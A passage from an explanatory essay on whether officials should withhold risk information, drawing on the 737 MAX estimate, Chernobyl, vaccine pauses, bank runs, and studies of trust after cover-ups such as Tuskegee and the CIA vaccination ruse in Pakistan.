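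On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over about 30 years, in a fleet they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by its Democratic staff, says that this estimate already allowed for the emergency directive, whereas Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) described it as the risk if the agency did not intervene. If the committee report is right, the FAA's own staff did not think that reminding pilots was enough in the long run.

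The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. On the FAA's figures, the short-term risk was much smaller than 15 crashes suggests. If 15 of 4,800 aircraft crash over 30 years, each aircraft has about a one in 9,600 chance of crashing each year. With about 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until July, the chance of another crash was roughly 3%. This is a lot of risk from a single known fault, but an official could have mistaken it for tolerable.

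The estimate also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly. If it had really been one in ten, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 25%. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance was to assume that pilots would respond in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

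Dow Jones reported that the FAA and Boeing publicly indicated a much lower risk than the estimate. On 14 February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and his colleagues briefed two senior congressmen on the Lion Air crash and called it a "one-off". On 10 March, the same software forced down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing all 157 people on board.

Calling the crash a one-off was reassuring and left out strong grounds for doubt, but nobody has shown that Bahrami knew of them. He later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA provided the document but refused to say which of its leaders had known about it. Bahrami had worked for the aerospace industry's trade association between two periods at the FAA, and the committee's staff accused the agency of being too close to Boeing. However, he had played no part in approving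 the 737 MAX. The agency may have misled Congress deliberately, or its staff may have failed to pass the alarming estimate up to the person giving the briefing.

The estimate became public at a hearing on 11 December 2019. Stephen Dickson, who had become head of the FAA that August, said the agency had thought the directive sufficient, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). He also told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash, but he later acknowledged in written answers that after the crash the agency had known about both the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS.

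### The FAA's standing abroad

On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, the FAA notified other countries that the 737 MAX was still fit to fly. It said it had no data to justify drawing conclusions or taking action. China grounded the aircraft the same day. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, and Canada on the morning of 13 March. The FAA, by then almost alone in still allowing flights, grounded it that afternoon.

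Foreign regulators had usually relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, but the European regulator insisted on its own review of the redesigned 737 MAX and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume 737 MAX passenger flights until January 2023, though poor relations between China and the United States may have contributed to that delay. The FAA's slowness after the second crash caused most of the initial damage to its credibility, since its estimate was still secret when other countries grounded the aircraft.

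In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS, which can act without a command from the pilot. It gives the FAA more control over the company employees who carry out safety approvals on its behalf, and lets the agency fine managers who interfere with them. Congress also ordered an independent review of the method behind the 2018 estimate.

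### Did silence protect the manufacturers?

The three groups of officials had very different information. Japan's ministries could count the dead, and the FAA had a crash and a forecast. The British department had a test result warning about a panel that, as far as its officials knew, had not yet killed anyone in the country, and a test result is much easier to forget than a ward full of patients.

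| Case | What officials had | When it became public or official | Evidence that they chose silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minamata | Advisers' finding of organic mercury, November 1959 | September 1968 | MITI's request to the health ministry, and the closure of the subcommittee |
| Grenfell cladding | Fire test results, September 2002 | 2021 | None for the tests, some for Lakanal House |
| 737 MAX | Estimate of more than 15 crashes, December 2018 | December 2019 | Unclear, because the FAA would not say who knew |

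The manufacturers all gained from official silence at first. Chisso kept its process running for more than eight years after the advisers' finding, and cladding companies could go on selling combustible panels for tall buildings. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

Compensation nearly bankrupted Chisso, and from 1978 the prefecture had to lend it money so it could keep paying victims. In 1979, a court convicted the company's former president and a former factory manager over the deaths. A study group at Japan's Environment Agency estimated in 1991 that the damage around Minamata Bay came to about 12.6 billion yen a year, roughly 100 times what pollution controls would have cost.

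Boeing lost more than $20 billion, and American airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months. Grounding it in December 2018 would also have been expensive, because the redesign took far longer than the FAA had expected and reviewers found other problems. But Boeing would have avoided the second crash, and probably much of the litigation and loss of confidence that followed it.

The cladding manufacturers faced lighter consequences. The government estimated in 2024 that making England's dangerous blocks of flats safe would cost about £16.6 billion, but most of the money was due to come from taxpayers, developers and building owners. Many owners of flats with combustible cladding could not sell them because lenders would not offer mortgages on them. Officials helped to shift the blame after the fire by insisting that their guidance had already banned the panels. The official responsible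 later accepted that this was a "false representation", though he denied trying to rewrite history.

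## Does telling the public about a risk cause harm?

Officials often defend their silence about a risk by saying that a warning would itself have done harm. People might panic, or lose confidence in something that protects them, such as a vaccine. If the danger never appeared, they might ignore the next warning. In a few cases, a warning could cause the harm it warned of, by teaching attackers how to do it or by starting a run on a bank. Some of these fears are much better founded than others.

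### Panic

In the early 1950s, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began looking for examples of panicked flight and found far fewer than he had expected. In 1963, he and two colleagues founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, which has since studied hundreds of disasters. Its researchers found that survivors mostly helped the people around them, often before rescuers arrived. Panicked flight happened mainly when people thought the only way out was about to close.

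People are more likely to react too slowly than to panic. In 1991, Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime described five evacuation exercises at an underground station in Newcastle, England. When passengers heard only an alarm bell, some were still in the station almost 15 minutes later. When staff used the loudspeakers to explain what was wrong and where to go, everyone was out in under six minutes.

Most of this evidence comes from fires, floods and earthquakes, which people can see or feel. An invisible danger such as radiation might frighten them differently.

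*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) looks at officials instead of the public. It proposes that officials fear panic, sometimes cause it and sometimes panic themselves, and its examples include the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it doesn't show how often any of this happens. But a frightened official can do more damage than a frightened member of the public, because thousands of people may act on the official's advice.

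Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on Wednesday, 28 March 1979. The next day, according to Dickinson College, Governor Dick Thornburgh said there was "no cause for alarm", including for pregnant women and little children. On Friday morning, the plant released radioactive gas, and a helicopter directly above the chimney measured 1,200 millirems (12 mSv) an hour. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission near Washington had just calculated that a serious leak would produce the same figure on the ground outside the plant. They took the helicopter's reading as confirmation of such a leak and recommended an evacuation.

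PBS reports that the release turned out to be overstated. But Thornburgh took the advice of the commission's chairman and told pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. This covered a few thousand people, yet 140,000 left within days.

In a survey for the commission afterwards, about nine in ten households where someone had left said the situation had seemed dangerous, and about eight in ten said the information had been confusing. The governor had reversed his advice to pregnant women in less than a day, so other residents could reasonably wonder whether his advice to them would change too.

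Most of those who left drove to friends or relatives without much trouble, so they were avoiding danger rather than panicking. Leaving spared them very little radiation, since the average dose within ten miles was about 0.08 mSv. But nobody knew that weekend how the accident would end, and engineers took years to discover that about half the core had melted. Accurate information might have kept many people at home, though probably not all.

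Thornburgh decided against a general evacuation partly because he feared panic. TribLive quotes him saying that "even a planned evacuation can cause panic, injury and loss of lives". He was right that an evacuation can kill, as Fukushima later showed, but the deaths there came from the disruption of moving, not from a stampede.

### Abortions after Chernobyl

Fear did much worse damage in Greece after the Chernobyl accident. In *The victims of chernobyl in Greece* (1987), Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues compared the number of births in January 1987 with the number expected and estimated that women had ended about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies. Japan's Ministry of the Environment gives the estimate as 23% of early pregnancies and puts the radiation dose in Greece below 1 mSv. Doctors do not usually expect radiation to harm a fetus at doses below about 100 mSv.

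The estimate is based on one month's births in one country, but it is hard to explain away. Greece legalised abortion on request in 1986, which makes the official count of abortions unreliable, but the estimate does not rely on that count. Postponed pregnancies alone cannot account for it either, because most of the babies due in January were conceived before the reactor exploded.

Postponement seems to explain most of the fall in Italian births. According to *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990), births were 7.2% below normal in February 1987 but 4.8% above it from April to June. The total for the first six months was 264,241, compared with an expected 263,659.

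The evidence from other countries is mixed. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) reports a rise in abortions and argues that public debate and anxiety "caused" more fetal deaths in Denmark than the accident did. But a later count across 15 European countries showed a significant increase in only two, Greece and Slovakia.

The Greek women who had abortions never got a clear statement of the risk. Trichopoulos and colleagues described conflicting reports, false rumours and obstetricians who at first thought abortion prudent. Better information reached the doctors within a few weeks. If officials had told them at the start how small the doses were and what dose would harm a fetus, most of these abortions would probably not have happened.

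Some evidence favours silence. In Soviet Ukraine and Belarus, where the fallout was much heavier and the authorities said very little, abortions did not rise significantly in 1986. But abortion was already so common there that a rise would have been hard to detect. Children also drank contaminated milk because the public was not warned. The Greek government could not have copied the Soviet silence, because the rest of Europe was already talking about the fallout.

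Confusing information about a risk does not always lead to more abortions. After the Fukushima accident, official information was often late and contradictory, but *Study Protocol for the Fukushima Health Management Survey* reports no significant increase in abortions or miscarriages. Japan's society of obstetricians published advice for pregnant women within days of the accident, which may have helped.

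### Loss of confidence

Officials may worry less about panic than about people refusing something that would protect them. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read an open account of a vaccine's good or bad features, while others read vague reassurance. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

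The officials' fear was therefore partly justified. Telling people about a vaccine's drawback can reduce the number who get vaccinated, and some people may die as a result. But avoiding the subject will not necessarily prevent that reduction.

Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argued that the hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so officials can answer it (Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*). They can explain that a side effect is much rarer than the deaths the vaccine prevents, but they have no such answer for someone who suspects them of hiding something and doesn't know what. But the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a text, so they cannot show whether the extra trust lasted or led anyone to get vaccinated later.

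Admitting that a figure is uncertain seems to do much less harm than admitting a drawback. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues first gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added only the statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the bare estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

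The researchers then combined four experiments, which had 4,249 participants in total. They measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect on | Adding a range | Adding a vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. In a further experiment with 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website, those who saw a range trusted the unemployment rate and the statisticians about as much as those who did not.

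These results might not apply to dangers, since unemployment figures do not frighten most people. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) ran a more relevant test in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They told participants that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding that the true figure could be between 10% and 34% did not affect trust in the source, but a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it.

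Officials can also overstate uncertainty. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website, which had said that vaccines do not cause autism, to say that nobody had ruled out a link. The evidence left very little doubt that there was no link. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less.

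### The vaccine pause of April 2021

On 13 April 2021, American health agencies asked doctors to stop using Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine while the agencies investigated six cases of a rare type of blood clot. Nearly seven million people had received the vaccine. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later. Critics had predicted that the pause would put people off all Covid-19 vaccines.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) used 56,193 responses to track the proportion of unvaccinated people who were hesitant. That proportion rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Much of the rise may have come from keen people getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group, rather than from anyone changing their mind.

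Interviewing the same people twice avoids this problem. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that researchers interviewed 1,143 unvaccinated people again after the pause began and found a modest overall shift in favour of vaccination.

The averages may hide some harm. Salmon and colleagues found that hesitancy among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents had been falling before the pause but rose during it. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* found that willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell sharply, while confidence in the other vaccines mostly held steady.

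*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, used actual vaccination figures and estimated that the pause did much more harm, leading to 1.2 million fewer first doses a week, or 11 million fewer by mid-June, and perhaps 500 additional deaths. Vaccinations did drop sharply after the pause, but by then more than half of American adults who wanted a vaccine soon had probably already had one, and supply was overtaking demand. The thesis had to estimate how fast vaccinations would have slowed without the pause, and a small error in that estimate could produce most of the 11 million.

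European countries offer a better comparison, because only some of them paused the AstraZeneca vaccine over similar clots in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused it with nine that did not. The estimated drop in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine was about half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The paper's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so they rule out a collapse in confidence but not a moderate loss. People in the other nine countries had also heard about the clots, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the news itself.

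Pausing a vaccine discloses a risk, but it also stops people from getting vaccinated. When South Africa followed the American pause, it had no other vaccine to use and lost two weeks as a new wave of infections was starting, according to PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*. Britain told the public about the AstraZeneca clots without pausing. Officials can be open about a possible danger even when pausing would do more harm than good.

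The American announcement might also have worked better if it had included more numbers. In a survey by Mishra and Dexter, summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 557 unvaccinated adults read official material that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. When asked how many reports there were, 58% guessed 100 or more.

### False alarms

In early 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu that resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government stopped the programme in December.

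Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the government in 1978. They criticised officials for being too confident in thin evidence and for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. The government could have stockpiled doses and waited to see whether the virus spread. Experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, but the public heard only that it was a real possibility. A warning that included those odds would have been much easier to defend when the epidemic failed to appear.

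The affair embarrassed the government, but it cannot show whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Tornado warnings provide better evidence because American forecasters issue thousands of them, and about three-quarters are false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the recent rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher.

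This is the best evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths. With a higher threshold for warnings, forecasters would also miss more real tornadoes, so it does not follow that they should warn less. Simmons and Sutter also could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

Including the probability in a warning may help here too. In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn described an experiment in which participants used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. People who know that a warning means a 30% chance have less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

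### Details that help an attacker

Late in 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin were preparing to publish research on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

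In December, a board of scientists that advised the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. The public would still have learned that such a virus was possible, but without the dangerous detail. Supporters of full publication replied that researchers needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses.

The board suggested giving the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody found a workable way to do this. Governments would have had to agree on who qualified and how to stop the information from spreading. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions and hearing that the ferret viruses were less deadly than many had feared, the board approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. Both appeared in full by June. No misuse has come to light, but this is weak reassurance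 because anyone can still read the method.

Software companies have a better solution, because they can usually remove the danger. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to write a patch and then publishes the details. Google's team that looks for such flaws normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the company might leave its customers exposed. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

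An intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw secret so that it can use it. According to press reports, the US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch, so an earlier warning would not have saved everyone, but it would have given them years to install the patch instead of two months.

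### Bank runs

Bank runs are the clearest case in which a warning can cause the event it warns about. Suppose 100 people have each deposited £1,000 in a bank that has lent the money to house buyers. If everyone waits, the bank can repay them all. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it gets only £80,000, so the first 80 people in the queue get their money and the other 20 get nothing. Anyone who expects a rush to withdraw should therefore join it, even if they know the bank is sound. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this argument formally in 1983.

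On 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Queues formed outside its branches the next day. The news frightened people, but they also had good reason to withdraw their money, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full. The queues disappeared after the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits on 17 September.

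In the autumn of 2008, the Bank of England lent up to £61.6 billion to two larger banks, HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland, and kept the loans secret for about a year. Neither suffered a run like Northern Rock's. The secrecy probably helped, although the government was also putting capital into banks at the time. But the shareholders of Lloyds, another bank, would have wanted to know about HBOS's emergency loans before they voted to take it over that November. They were not told, and they then lost a great deal of money.

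Publishing bad news about banks does not always start a run. In May 2009, American regulators named ten large banks that needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital to survive a deeper recession. Investors were calmer afterwards, partly because the government had promised to provide any capital the banks could not raise themselves.

### When is it right to withhold?

The better cases for silence have several features in common, and most of the silences about fallout, beef and cladding lacked them.

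Officials should withhold as little as they can. In the H5N1 dispute, the board wanted to withhold the methods but disclose the danger. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could likewise have kept its bomb designs secret and published its fallout forecasts. Bank support is a rare exception because disclosing it can itself cause the harm.

Officials should also decide at the start what date or event will end the silence. A software company gets 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. Since 2010, American law has required the Federal Reserve to disclose, about two years after each loan, which banks borrowed from its emergency lending window. By then the news is unlikely to start a bank run, but the officials responsible may still be in office to answer for the decision. By contrast, Macmillan's government could withhold the Windscale report for 30 years.

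When a risk is kept secret from the public, the people told about it should be those who can reduce it. Microsoft needed to know about the flaw in Windows because it could write a patch. The AEC warned film manufacturers, but they could protect only their film.

Withholding information about a risk is hardest to defend when people could use it to protect themselves without harming anyone else. A family in Utah could have switched to powdered milk without endangering its neighbours. Pregnant women in Greece could also have protected themselves with accurate information about the dose, although their main danger was an unnecessary abortion. But a depositor who empties an account during a bank run leaves less for everyone else, so warning depositors one by one doesn't make them safer as a group.

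Finally, somebody outside the agency should review the decision, since the people who made it may be protecting their own reputations. This can be done without publishing the secret. After MPs complained that Parliament had not known about the Treasury's guarantee for some of the 2008 bank loans, the Treasury promised to tell the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence about any similar guarantee. American rules published in 2017 require officials from several departments to decide whether the government may keep a software flaw secret, and to reconsider each year. This is a weaker check than telling a committee of the legislature, because those officials all work for the same president.

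## What happens to public trust when the silence is discovered?

Researchers who study risk have long expected trust to fall quickly when people discover an official silence, and to recover slowly if at all. The idea comes largely from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that people build trust slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it. His evidence was an April 1992 survey that asked 103 people to imagine reading 45 news reports about a nuclear power plant and to say how much each report, if it were the only news they had, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers.

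Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers, which ran from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Reports of falsified records, a cover-up and lying to the government were among the most damaging, and lowered trust much more than a report of a serious accident that staff had brought under control. Hearing that there was no evidence of managers withholding information raised trust less than most of the other good news.

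### Later tests of the asymmetry

Part of this asymmetry probably came from the choice of industry. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so bad news about it confirmed what they thought. Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food for *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004). People with clear views for or against the food interpreted news to fit those views, but bad news still counted for more than good news among the undecided. The finding about undecided people matters here because most people have no settled opinion about a risk that officials have kept from them.

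Existing distrust also makes good news less effective. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry trusted it less than others did after hearing either good or bad news about it.

Trust also responds differently to single events and general policies. White and Eiser (2005) separated the two kinds of news in Slovic's work in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, and found that the asymmetry was much smaller for policies. Bad events moved trust by 5.10 points and good ones by 2.50, whereas bad policies moved it by 4.35 and good ones by 3.64. In a second study, good policies in the pharmaceutical industry had more effect than bad ones. An agency that has lost trust may therefore gain more from a standing rule requiring it to publish its results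 than from publishing one awkward report.

All these people were reacting to imaginary news. Eiser and two colleagues were able to study a real disaster because they had surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident. When they surveyed the same people again afterwards, opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

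### The accident or the cover-up?

When an official silence is discovered, the public usually learns both that something dangerous happened and that officials hid it. Eiser and White described an experiment that separated the two. Participants read about eight events at a nuclear plant, in which the managers had judged a danger rightly or wrongly and had or had not been open about it. On a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose by an average of 0.22 when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not.

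Trust fell heavily only when managers had missed a real danger and then hidden their mistake. It fell much less when they admitted that they had ignored corrosion in a storage tank, even though the tank had leaked toxic material. Trust rose when managers shut the plant and warned residents because of a faulty alarm. The evidence on tornado warnings suggests that repeated false alarms can do harm even if a single one does not.

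This is the most direct evidence that concealment itself does damage. But the participants learned of the concealment immediately and with certainty, while the public usually hears about it years later, from people whom officials contradict.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

The best measurements of what people do after discovering an official deception come from medicine. In the two main cases, researchers could count vaccinations, visits to doctors or deaths instead of relying on what people said they would do, although neither case is an official silence about a technological risk.

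From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied the course of syphilis in 399 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors let the men believe they were receiving treatment and withheld penicillin, the standard cure from the mid-1940s. Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) estimated how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study affected Black men aged 45 to 74. They compared these men with white men and with Black women, before and after the disclosure, at different distances from Tuskegee. They assumed that Black men who lived closer would identify more with the victims. A change that affected everyone, or all Black men equally, would cancel out in this comparison.

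For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, Black men made 1.29 fewer doctor visits a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20% to 30%. Their death rate rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated from these figures that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap with white men in 1980.

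*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a later reanalysis in an economics journal, disputes this result. It accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have created mistrust but finds no credible evidence that the study raised Black men's mortality. It also calls the original analysis's methods faulty and the theory behind them unsupported.

Distance from Tuskegee is also a rough guide to how strongly a man reacted, because the story was national news. When Alsan and Wanamaker repeated their analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee, between 2% and 8% of those places produced an effect at least as large. They had no data from before 1972 on how trust in doctors varied with distance, and used a 1998 survey in which Black men closer to Tuskegee were more mistrustful. The fall in visits to doctors is therefore reasonable evidence of harm, but the 1.4-year estimate is too uncertain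 to use as a measure of how much harm deception does.

Mistrust also doesn't always change behaviour. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a survey in which Black Americans were more afraid than white Americans of being used as guinea pigs in medical research, but about equally willing to take part.

### The fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In March 2011, the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as cover to try to collect DNA from children in a compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was living. A Pakistani doctor ran the campaign, and the health workers he hired did not know its purpose. The Guardian revealed the operation that July. The Pakistani Taliban, who had been spreading rumours about vaccines for years, then told parents that health workers were spies and that the polio vaccine would sterilise Muslim children.

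*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the news, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected parents to hear and believe the Taliban's messages more often where those parties had won more votes in 2008. Vaccination rates fell by 23–39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th.

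The data are unusually good. The main sample covered 18,795 children, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccine recorded on the child's vaccination card. The number of vaccination drives had changed similarly in the two kinds of district, so parents were probably refusing vaccines rather than missing the chance to get them. A one standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to double the average.

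These figures measure the combined effect of the news and the propaganda. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the two economists say the ruse lent credibility to rumours that were already circulating. A similar discovery might do much less damage where nobody is waiting to exploit it. But the comparison between districts would miss any loss of confidence that was the same across the country.

### Trust after Fukushima

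The best survey evidence involving a technology comes from Japan. For *Examining Public Trust in Risk‐Managing Organizations After a Major Disaster*, Nakayachi (2015) asked 1,192 people in 2008 and another 1,138 in 2012 how much they trusted the organisations that managed various hazards. By 2012, the public knew that officials had held back the radiation maps and that three reactors had melted down. Trust had fallen in the organisations dealing with nuclear accidents and earthquakes, but for many other hazards it had stayed the same or risen.

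The surveys can't show how much of the fall in trust was due to concealment. The organisations responsible for dealing with earthquakes also lost trust, although they had hidden nothing comparable, so failing to protect people probably reduces trust even without a cover-up.

Nakayachi, Kudo and Ozaki (2014), in *Trust in Organisations Closely Linked to the Risks of the Great East Japan Earthquake*, come closer to isolating the effect of the discoveries. They measured 639 people's trust in eight organisations immediately after the earthquake and again a year later. Most of the revelations about the maps and meltdowns came between the two surveys, yet trust in six organisations did not change. This suggests that the revelations did limited damage beyond the disaster itself, though they may have reduced trust in the other two.

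### Who loses trust?

The body responsible usually loses the most trust, but others in the same role can lose some too. In another of Eiser and White's experiments, reading about one doctor's mistake greatly lowered people's trust in that doctor and, to a lesser extent, their trust in doctors generally. Pakistani health workers fared worse, as parents turned away from them because of a foreign intelligence agency's deception that most of the workers had known nothing about.

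Governments as a whole can also lose trust after a disaster. The Edelman Trust Barometer, a public relations firm's annual survey, put trust in the Japanese government at 51% before Fukushima and 25% the year after. Trust in charities and campaign groups, which had not been hiding radiation data, also fell by about 20 points, so the general mood may explain much of the government's drop.

The evidence on scientists is less clear. The Japanese government concluded from other surveys that trust in scientists had fallen overall. Nakayachi argued that the method of those surveys could not support that conclusion. He also argued that scientists assess most of the hazards for which his own surveys found no loss of trust.

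### Does distrust spread to other technologies?

Nakayachi's surveys suggest that distrust mostly does not spread to unrelated hazards. The weak link between mad cow disease and Europe's hostility to genetically modified food also suggests this.

In Pakistan, distrust did spread, but within medicine. The CIA's campaign used hepatitis B vaccine, but Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured a fall in vaccination for polio, measles and a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors and more likely to use informal ones. Distrust seems to spread through the people and institutions involved. The same health workers offered all of these vaccines, whereas the organisations that managed Japan's reactors had little to do with its food or medicines.

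### How long does recovery take?

Trust may be harder to rebuild after deception than after other failures. In 2006, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues published an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to hand money to a partner who might keep it all. After a partner had behaved badly, a run of fair behaviour restored participants' trust, but if the partner had also lied to them about it, their trust never fully recovered, even with an apology. The experiment lasted minutes, so its results may not show how much trust a government can rebuild in ten years.

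The Tuskegee evidence suggests that distrust can last for decades. Alsan and Wanamaker found a trace of it in the survey taken 26 years after the syphilis study was exposed. About 50 years after, Black residents near Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get Covid-19 vaccines, according to the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust*. But many other events affected Black Americans' relationship with medicine in those years, so the syphilis study cannot explain all of that gap.

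Other cases look more hopeful. Britain's Food Standards Agency had wide public trust two decades after it took over from a discredited ministry. In Japan, a poll by the Asahi newspaper in February 2023 found, for the first time since Fukushima, that a majority supported restarting reactors. Fuel prices had risen sharply by then, so people may have wanted cheaper electricity without trusting the regulator any more than before.

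Replacing an agency may help because a new one starts without its predecessor's record. Proving that the old one has become more competent may not be enough, because Nakayachi and colleagues found that trust in less trusted organisations depended more on whether people thought those organisations shared their values.

### Was trust falling anyway?

Trust in government fell in many countries for reasons unrelated to hidden risks. In 1964, 77% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. By 1974, only 36% did. Vietnam and Watergate are much better explanations for that drop than the Nevada fallout, on which Congress had not yet held its main hearings.

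Britain's record is similar. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the proportion of people who trusted governments most of the time to put the country's needs above their party's fell from 33% in 1991 to 24% in 1994. It was 22% in 1996, shortly after ministers announced the link between BSE and human deaths, so almost all of the fall came before the discovery. The question is about politicians' motives rather than food safety, so people could have lost faith in official statements about beef without changing their answer.

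This objection is therefore strong against anyone who blames a national decline in trust on one scandal, but weaker against the Tuskegee and Pakistan studies. A decline that affected every group and district equally would not produce the differences in their results.

### Silences that nobody discovers

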